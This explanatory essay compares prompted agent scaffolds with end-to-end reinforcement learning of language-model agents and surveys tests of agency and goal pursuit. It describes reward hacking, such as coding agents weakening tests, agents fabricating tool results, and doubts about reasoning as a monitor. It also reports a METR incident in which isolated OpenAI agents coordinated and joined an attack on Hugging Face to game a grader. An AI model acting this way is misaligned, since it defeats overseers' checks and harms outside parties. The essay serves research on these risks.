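MiniMax's account doesn't isolate what each stage contributes, and neither do accounts of the leading models that people use every day. Wei and colleagues' results with prompted models suggest that training in reasoning may help. QwQ-32B, which had such training, scored 22.4% on WebArena-Lite, while Qwen2.5-32B, a general model of the same size and family, scored 16.9%. OpenAI's o3, another reasoning model, completed 65 tasks (39.4%) with prompting alone. The trained Llama completed 74, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, training on the right kind of task was enough to make Llama competitive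 with only 8 billion parameters.

### What people expected in 2023

Before any of these results, researchers disagreed about whether such training would matter much. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that agents built by prompting were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Each language model call in such an agent solves a task people can understand, and the calls communicate in text people can read. Each step imitates what a person would do or approve of, and nobody has to specify a measurable goal, which is the usual source of reward gaming.

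In the discussion under the post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that this describes a narrow design that has had little success. Auto-GPT, an early program in which a model split a goal into subtasks, did not really work. Habryka expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments instead, which he considered one of the worst ways to build them because the results would be hard to audit.

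Christiano replied that end-to-end optimisation would make "at most marginal differences in efficacy", probably smaller than those from training on human feedback. Habryka expected a big difference in task performance, but did not claim to be very confident.

Another commenter defended scaffolds with the example of Voyager, a Minecraft agent that receives the game state as text and writes code to play. Removing parts of its scaffold made it worse. The commenter wrote that training end to end might do better still, but it is expensive, and for many tasks somebody will build a clumsy scaffold that works passably well before anyone trains a model. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that it reflected what Voyager's developers had access to, and that a company like OpenAI would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and then a simpler scaffold that mattered less.

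Habryka was right that the gains are substantial, at least for small models on the kinds of task they trained on. End-to-end training more than doubled the success rate on websites of a model trained by imitation. Outsiders can't run the comparison for the largest models, because they would need the same model without its reinforcement learning. But the prediction about scaffolds fits Dan and colleagues' 2026 finding that the choice of scaffold hardly affected the success of three strong coding models.

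Christiano also predicted that even with end-to-end reinforcement learning, models would keep using reasoning steps that at least look understandable, breaking tasks into pieces people can follow, and working with tools made for people. This prediction has held up well. Search-R1 writes short thoughts and ordinary queries, and coding agents type commands into a terminal. Outcome rewards would have allowed stranger habits, but these probably didn't develop because training starts from a model of human text and only has to make some of its existing behaviour more frequent.

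Christiano's safety argument for prompted agents is harder to apply to agents trained end to end. He thought prompted agents might become as useful as people before any serious gaming of rewards appeared, partly because they need no measurable goal, but outcome-based training introduces one.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

A prompted loop needs no training. It also works with models whose weights the developer can't change, including most of the strongest ones. The developer can switch to a better model on the day it comes out. A change to the scaffold takes effect on the next run, as when Goedecke added the tool that the agent had been missing.

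For a task that comes up only a few times, spending more on each attempt is usually cheaper than training. Training saves money when the saving per task, multiplied by the number of tasks, exceeds the cost of training. If another model replaces the trained one after six months, the trained model will handle fewer tasks over which to recover that cost.

A prompted loop still needs someone to write the prompt, and Verma and colleagues warn that hand-picked examples may not scale to a field with many kinds of problem. This matters less for newer models that need no examples, though they need none partly because their developers have trained them to use tools.

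The trajectories from a prompted loop can also become training data. According to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), AgentTuning, Agent-FLAN and FireAct collect trajectories from a strong prompted model and fine-tune smaller models on them. *Training the Orchestrator* does the same for planning problems but keeps a trajectory only if outside software certifies that it ended in a valid plan. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ETO, which also uses failed trajectories, training a model to prefer successful ones over them.

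*PACT* (2026) notes that imitation can hold a model too closely to the expert's sequence of calls when several others would have worked. It therefore trains on both expert trajectories and outcome rewards. For many developers, then, the prompted loop is the first stage of training.

### What the training costs

Jin and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. At 512 attempts per step, that makes 256,000 attempts, each with up to four actions. This is a modest amount of computation for a research group, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters, improved at one task, and observed only short passages. By contrast, a single web page can take up thousands of tokens, and Wei and colleagues had to run several separate browsers at once to collect attempts fast enough.

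The environment is often the harder part. It has to reset itself and keep working over hundreds of thousands of runs. The LessWrong post *some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* adds that the agent must be able to solve the task in the intended way, and at scale. The post also describes a model that seemed to copy the style of one task's solution and wandered around when it could have acted directly. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* judged that AI systems would struggle to build good environments mostly on their own. Software can already generate tool-use tasks, and Szot and colleagues produced more than 450,000 this way, but the quantity doesn't show whether the tasks are good.

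Training also adapts a model to flaws in its environment. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a search engine that returned random text. The model quickly learned to stop searching, which was the right response to that engine. When trained with a simple keyword search engine instead, it gradually searched more often, and with better engines, training was more stable and the final results were better. A developer can replace a bad search engine in a prompted loop in minutes, but a model that has learned not to search may need more training before it benefits from a new one.

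Training also requires a way to check the results. Exact matching works for a factual question such as where Britney Spears was born, and WebArena can check for a confirmation message or the expected text on the final page. No such rule exists for a market report or advice to a customer. For these tasks, *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) has another language model calculate the rewards. This makes training possible on more tasks, but the agent then learns to produce whatever the scoring model rates highly.

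Every checkable reward leaves out a little of what the developer wants, so training can reinforce behavior that gets the reward without doing the task properly. In Search-R1, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. A coding agent rewarded when the tests pass can repair the program or weaken the tests. If one attempt in eight weakens the tests and the other seven fail without cheating, the one that cheated gets an advantage of +2.65, and training reinforces what it did. A prompted model may also cheat, especially if its developer trained it on rewards of this kind, but running the loop doesn't make it more likely to cheat in later runs.

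### Is a scaffold easier to inspect?

*ReAct* claimed that its format makes an agent easier to understand and control because a reader can tell what came from the model's memory and what the environment returned, see the basis of each decision in the thoughts, and correct the agent by editing them. In the paper's ALFWorld example, a person deleted a false thought and added hints to a later one, which changed what the agent did without retraining. This supports the claim about control. But the hints also gave the agent new help, so the example doesn't show that the agent's original thoughts were the reasons for its original actions.

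Thoughts can clearly influence actions, but later work gives reason to doubt that they always explain them. In 2025, Bhambri and colleagues found that two GPT models performed about as well with placebo thoughts as with real ones, but Claude did not. In 2026, Che and colleagues' agent used the microwave right after predicting that this wouldn't work.

Outcome-based training may make this worse, because the reward in a system like Search-R1 depends only on the final answer. If the false thought about Beyoncé had happened to lead to the right city, training would have made that thought more likely. The reward favours true explanations only because they tend to produce correct answers. That tendency is stronger in hard tasks, where a model needs its written steps to reach the answer, than in easy ones.

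Commenters under Christiano's post later disagreed on this point. Habryka had predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, because more of the reasoning would happen inside the model. One commenter considered this largely refuted, citing research in which transformers could not reliably combine even two facts without writing down the step between them. Replies pointed out that models already solve most ordinary questions with no visible reasoning, and that DeepSeek's written reasoning had started to look strange. The two positions are compatible if written reasoning is most informative on tasks near the limit of a model's ability. Reading it would then help somewhat with monitoring difficult plans, but very little with catching simple misbehaviour.

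The program executes the actions and inserts the observations, so its log of both is accurate with or without end-to-end training. A person can read Search-R1's queries as easily as ReAct's.

End-to-end training hides the rule behind the actions. One version of ReAct stops searching after seven steps and takes a vote among answers from memory, and anyone can find that rule in the code and change it. Search-R1's code limits it to four actions, but within that limit the weights determine when it searches again and when it answers. To find out why it made the unnecessary search for McComb, a developer would have to run experiments on the model. The same is true of any decision that a prompted loop leaves to its model, so a scaffold is easier to inspect only to the extent that its code, rather than the model, determines what it does.

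## Does the loop make a language model behave like an agent?

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever selects the actions, so every loop described so far contains one. People who doubt that a language model is an agent usually mean something stronger, though not always the same thing. Models trained for agent work often find a way around a failed action, and they usually act differently once they know their actions have different effects. But no experiment has shown that a language model has lasting goals of its own.

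### Four senses of the word

In the weakest sense, an agent is a system that acts in a loop, so that the result of one output can influence the next. Anyone can check whether a system meets this definition by reading its code.

A stronger sense of "agent" requires the system to adjust when an action fails. The test is to break a tool and see whether the system still finishes the task. The system fails if it repeats the same call until the steps run out or if it invents the result.

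Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Its chance of finding the cheese is

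$$P(\text{cheese}\mid\text{right})=0.75\cdot0.9+0.25\cdot0.1=0.70,$$

and 0.30 if it tries to go left. If someone makes the ice so slippery that the mouse reaches the intended side only a quarter of the time, the two numbers swap. A mouse that knows this and now heads left is an agent. A mouse that still heads right was only following a habit that happened to work.

A system can pass the recovery test and fail this one. A program that retries every failed call three times will often recover, but it would retry three times regardless of what the call did. A thermostat also fails, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold.

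Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, because its weights no longer change. In an experiment from the previous section, for example, the model quickly learned during training to stop using a search engine that returned random text.

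A language model in a loop has fixed weights, but its actions depend on the history, which can include evidence that the effects of those actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues class people as agents partly because we can tell them that an action now has a different effect. We can tell a language model this too.

In the strongest sense, an agent has lasting goals of its own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency in roughly this way, as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. A test for this kind of agency needs to check whether the system keeps pursuing a goal for a long time, even when its context pushes it towards something else, and whether it pursues that goal when nobody has assigned it.

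### The simulator and the characters

Many AI alignment researchers think of a language model as a simulator. Its training texts come from millions of people with conflicting beliefs and aims, so to predict the next word well, it has to infer what sort of person is writing and continue accordingly. It can write a detective and a murderer in the same story without sharing the aims of either. On this view, a ReAct prompt describes a character who looks things up until the question is answered, and the model continues that character's notes. Only the character has a goal, and a different prompt would produce a character with the opposite goal.

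Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia. Each article had a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without telling it who wrote each one. The network's own articles fell into the same three groups, at 31%, 33% and 36%. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's activations halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for the first type of author, 89% of its output was consistent with that type.

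The network as a whole has no particular beliefs about its toy world, since one article may contradict the next. Andreas concludes that it is not an agent of any of the three types but can easily be made to act like one.

The argument is strongest for a model trained only to predict text, because such a model doesn't write the text it trains on, so its training never rewards it for steering events. Reinforcement learning in a loop does reward this. Douglas and colleagues point out that simulated agents choose each move as if a less competent player would make the next one, and retraining the model on its own actions also removes this handicap. The character the model plays may have come from the training texts, but after enough of this training the model no longer plays it as those texts would predict.

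### Does the model perceive what it has done?

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compares language models with living things using active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, a brain tries to reduce the difference between what it predicts and what it senses, either by correcting its predictions or by acting on the world until they come true. A language model also learns by reducing prediction errors, and its output also affects the world, for instance when people carry out a plan it has written or publish its text on the web.

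Kulveit and colleagues argue that a language model differs from an animal because it hardly perceives these effects. An animal sees at once what its movement did, but the consequences of a model's answers reach the weights only when developers train a successor on newer text, which in 2023 happened about once a year. The model also receives its own output as part of its input, with nothing to mark which text it wrote. They liken this to a psychiatric condition in which people can't distinguish their own actions from outside influences, and they recommend marking the model's own text, much as Ortega and colleagues do.

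They illustrate why the missing feedback matters with the example of a person who sees only footage from dozens of security cameras and has to work out which person on the screens is them. Knowing what their own hair looks like would help, but they could find out for certain by waving a hand and seeing who on the screens waves.

A ReAct loop lets a model act and observe the result within seconds. For example, it can open a fridge, read what is inside and use that to choose its next action. Kulveit and colleagues accept that learning from the context and live web search provide a "minimal version" of the loop between action and observation, but they think these lack an effect on later training. They expected developers to add this effect in three increasingly direct ways: training new models on published text generated by older ones, fine-tuning on users' conversations, and updating the weights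 continuously during use.

Feedback placed in the context as an observation influences the next action at once, but only until the program deletes the text or starts a new task. For example, a model whose weights stay fixed could use the layout of a company's database during one task and lack that information in the next. Feedback used to change the weights affects every later conversation, including those on unrelated subjects.

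Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared learning through the context with learning through weight updates. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four settings, such as 22 issues in one software project or 44 faulty queries to one financial database. The model made 16 scored attempts at each new task before it could learn from them. Without learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping the text of past attempts in the context raised this to 49.4%, a larger gain than any form of weight update achieved alone. Adding GRPO updates to the best version raised the success rate to 51.6%.

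A model learning on the job, then, improves mostly through its context. But the weights were updated on only a few dozen tasks, so the result doesn't show what continuous updating would do over months. With past attempts in its context, the model looked things up less, but it often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its answer. Updating the weights with GRPO seemed to partly restore these checks.

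Kulveit and colleagues also predicted that a tighter loop would make models change the world to fit their predictions. Something similar happened in Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, where the model collapsed into issuing predictable but useless commands, although the observation loss didn't directly reward it for choosing them.

A third position is that the scaffold turns a model without goals into a useful worker. This fits the simulator view but doesn't depend on it. The task is a line of text at the top of the context, and the program controls when the loop stops. If someone replaces that line, the same model will work on the new task just as readily. Rozanov and Rei found that models did better when they restated the goal at every step, which supports this position because it suggests that the goal's place in the text matters. The position leaves open whether training has also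 given the model aims that no prompt mentions.

### Effort and distraction

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Only the second says anything about how strongly it pursues a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this measure:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb E[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb E[R_{\text{full}}]-\mathbb E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

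$R_\pi$ is the model's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. If acting at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16 cm, then its score is ½.

To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one task, the model had to choose two blocks, from at most five, to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model to find the height of a single block and recorded how far off its estimate was. They then simulated which tower it would have built with errors of that size.

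Most of the eight models tested in LangChain loops in early 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. In another test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the models that had scored higher were generally more likely to rebuild it.

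These models are old now, and their low scores don't necessarily reflect a lack of purpose. Developers often train models to give short answers, which would also discourage repeated measurements. Everitt and colleagues tried reasoning models too but couldn't evaluate them systematically, because the models frequently made up the environment's responses.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes drawn in text. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the model picked up the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Other mazes had a key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of those runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were steps towards the key.

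Removing the door is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, because it changes what the key accomplishes. The model's behaviour changed to match in most runs, but in the other 17% it still picked up the key, which looks like habit. In stories and games a key nearly always matters, so a model that continues familiar patterns would tend to pick it up. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% when the maze had no key.

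Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map from the model's activations, including the model's own position and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves broadly agreed with the map and plans. This counts against the idea that the model picks each move by surface patterns alone, though decoding a map doesn't prove that the model uses it.

### Failed actions and changed environments

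Recovery from failed actions varies widely. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) introduced realistic faults such as locked databases and truncated results. Agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, and in 6% to 26% of the runs with faults, they confidently gave a made-up answer.

Results are better on other tasks. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool errors while agents edited files and issues in a private copy of GitLab, and tested whether recovery advice helped. In the main comparison, advice changed the success rate by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 percentage points in three conditions. The last two results were inconclusive because some outcomes were missing. With revised advice, the older GPT-4o mini improved, but OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude already completed every recoverable case. The prompt gave the agents the exact text to write, so the tasks were easier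 than most real work.

Sometimes the scaffold handles recovery from an error. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), LangChain has middleware that retries failed tool calls, and a Google plugin retries them up to three times and adds guidance for the model. A log of a successful run may therefore contain a recovery that needed no decision from the model.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation to changed effects most directly, in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They started with terminal tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve, and used the same model to identify the assumptions behind its solutions, such as being able to write to a certain folder. They then changed the environment so that an assumption no longer held, without telling the agent. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and GPT-5.5 could still find a new one. All seven models ran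 in the same scaffold and attempted each task five times. The table shows success rates in percent for four of the models on one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Original environment | Changed environment |
|:--|--:|--:|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 |
| Average of all seven | 84.1 | 53.4 |

GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 in the original environment but fell well behind it in the changed one, so skill at a task is a poor predictor of adaptability. On a harder set, GPT-5.5 dropped only nine points, from 88.8% to 79.7%.

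When the researchers described the change in the instructions, without saying how to deal with it, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average. This version of the test comes closest to Kenton and colleagues' definition, which allows the agent to know about the change. By that definition, the models largely qualify as agents. They do worse when they have to discover the change themselves.

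The models had more trouble adapting to the change than noticing it. A model that labelled the trajectories judged that GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5% of attempts, and Grok in only 47.1%. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed. Such labels are somewhat uncertain. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two AI judges agreed much less about types of behaviour than about whether an answer was correct.

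Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to help a model adapt to changed environments. It raised Qwen3-8B's success from 36.3% to 56.9% in the original environments but only from 7.1% to 11.1% in the changed ones. When half of the training tasks had changed environments, success in changed environments rose to 29.5%, with no loss on the original tasks. It rose further, to 37.9%, when the model also trained to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Adaptability therefore depends heavily on what the training environments require, and a loop around the model doesn't guarantee it.

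### Holding on to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had models manage the investments of a fictional firm. The system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received emails and news articles containing pressure to pursue a conflicting goal, such as higher profits. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some degree.

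Newer models resist this pressure much better. When Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini held its goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had another model take over, given the system prompt and the transcript. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it well, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

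The simulator view predicts this. The transcript shows a manager who has abandoned the assigned goal, and the next model continues as that manager. The models that recovered gave the instruction more weight than the record of past actions. But unclear instructions may explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini did worse when the prompt didn't state that the agent should also use the money in its existing investments.

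In another experiment, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen and the version of Claude without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. Neither response is evidence of a goal that belongs to the model, because the old goal had also come from a prompt.

Written thoughts similarly influence the model's actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted part of the reasoning from one decision into the prompt for another. The model then assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the inserted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally chosen. The model largely acts on the reasoning in its context, even when that reasoning comes from a different situation.

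In July 2026, a group of agents pursued an aim that nobody had assigned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Their common aim was to get a passing score from an automated grader, often on tasks that had mistakenly been made impossible. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. Some ran experiments for the group that put their own tasks at risk.

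These agents adjusted to failures, divided up the work and kept going for days. They also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so the prompt alone doesn't explain their behaviour. But they were still aiming for a passing score on a task that someone had given them. The incident is strong evidence that the agents worked together to pursue an aim over a long period, but weaker evidence that the models would have had this aim without the task. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

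### Three systems, four tests

The table applies the four tests to Toolformer, to the original ReAct loop with PaLM-540B, and to the stronger models of 2025 and 2026 trained for agent work.

| Test | Toolformer | Prompted ReAct loop | Model trained for agent work |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| Acts in a loop | Barely, with one call per input | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusts when an action fails | No, because it can't make another call | Sometimes, but it often repeats itself | Often, depending on the model and the fault |
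| Changes its behaviour if its actions have different effects | Not after training | Possibly within a task, if an observation reveals the change | Mostly when told of the change, less often when it has to find out |
| Has lasting goals of its own | No sign of any | No sign of any; the prompt sets the goal | Holds assigned goals for a long time; nobody has shown that it has its own |

Toolformer's training process behaves more like an agent than Toolformer does. If the calculator had returned random numbers, its results would rarely have made the next words easier to predict, so the filter would have rejected nearly all the calls and the model would have learned not to use the calculator. As with the thermostat, most of what looks like purpose in Toolformer comes from the process that made it.

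ReAct's entry in the third row is a guess based on how the loop works, because Yao and colleagues never changed what the actions did. The failures they recorded, such as repeating a step or not rewording a failed search, suggest that PaLM would not have adapted reliably to such a change.

### Scaffold, training or imitation?

Current agents are models trained on human text and with reinforcement learning, then run inside a scaffold. Any of these three could produce their purposeful behaviour, and most experiments test all three at once.

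The scaffold is the easiest part to isolate because researchers can replace it without changing the model. Singh and colleagues used one scaffold for all seven models, so it can't be the sole cause of the large differences in adaptation between them. But the same scaffold may have raised or lowered every score, and none of the models can act without one.

Separating the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation is much harder, because reinforcement learning builds on a model that can already imitate persistent people. When an agent spends days trying to trick a grader, it may be because training rewarded high scores, because the model has read a lot about determined hackers, or both. The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle this, because it would fit either explanation. Nobody can check by removing text about people pursuing goals from the training data, because very little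 text would be left.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* gives a more general reason for doubt. Its experiments put an objective in the prompt and traced how it led to deception inside the model. Even with a complete account of that process, the objective could have come entirely from outside the model, and according to the paper, no known experiment on deception rules this out. The maps and plans that Arghal and colleagues decoded have the same limitation. They help explain how the model reached the goal square, but the researchers had told it to go there.

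A better test would run a model in the same scaffold before and after reinforcement learning, on many unrelated tasks, with no goal in the prompt. If the model kept returning to the same aim only after reinforcement learning, that training would be the likely source. If it did so both before and after, the aim would more likely come from the text it had learned to imitate.
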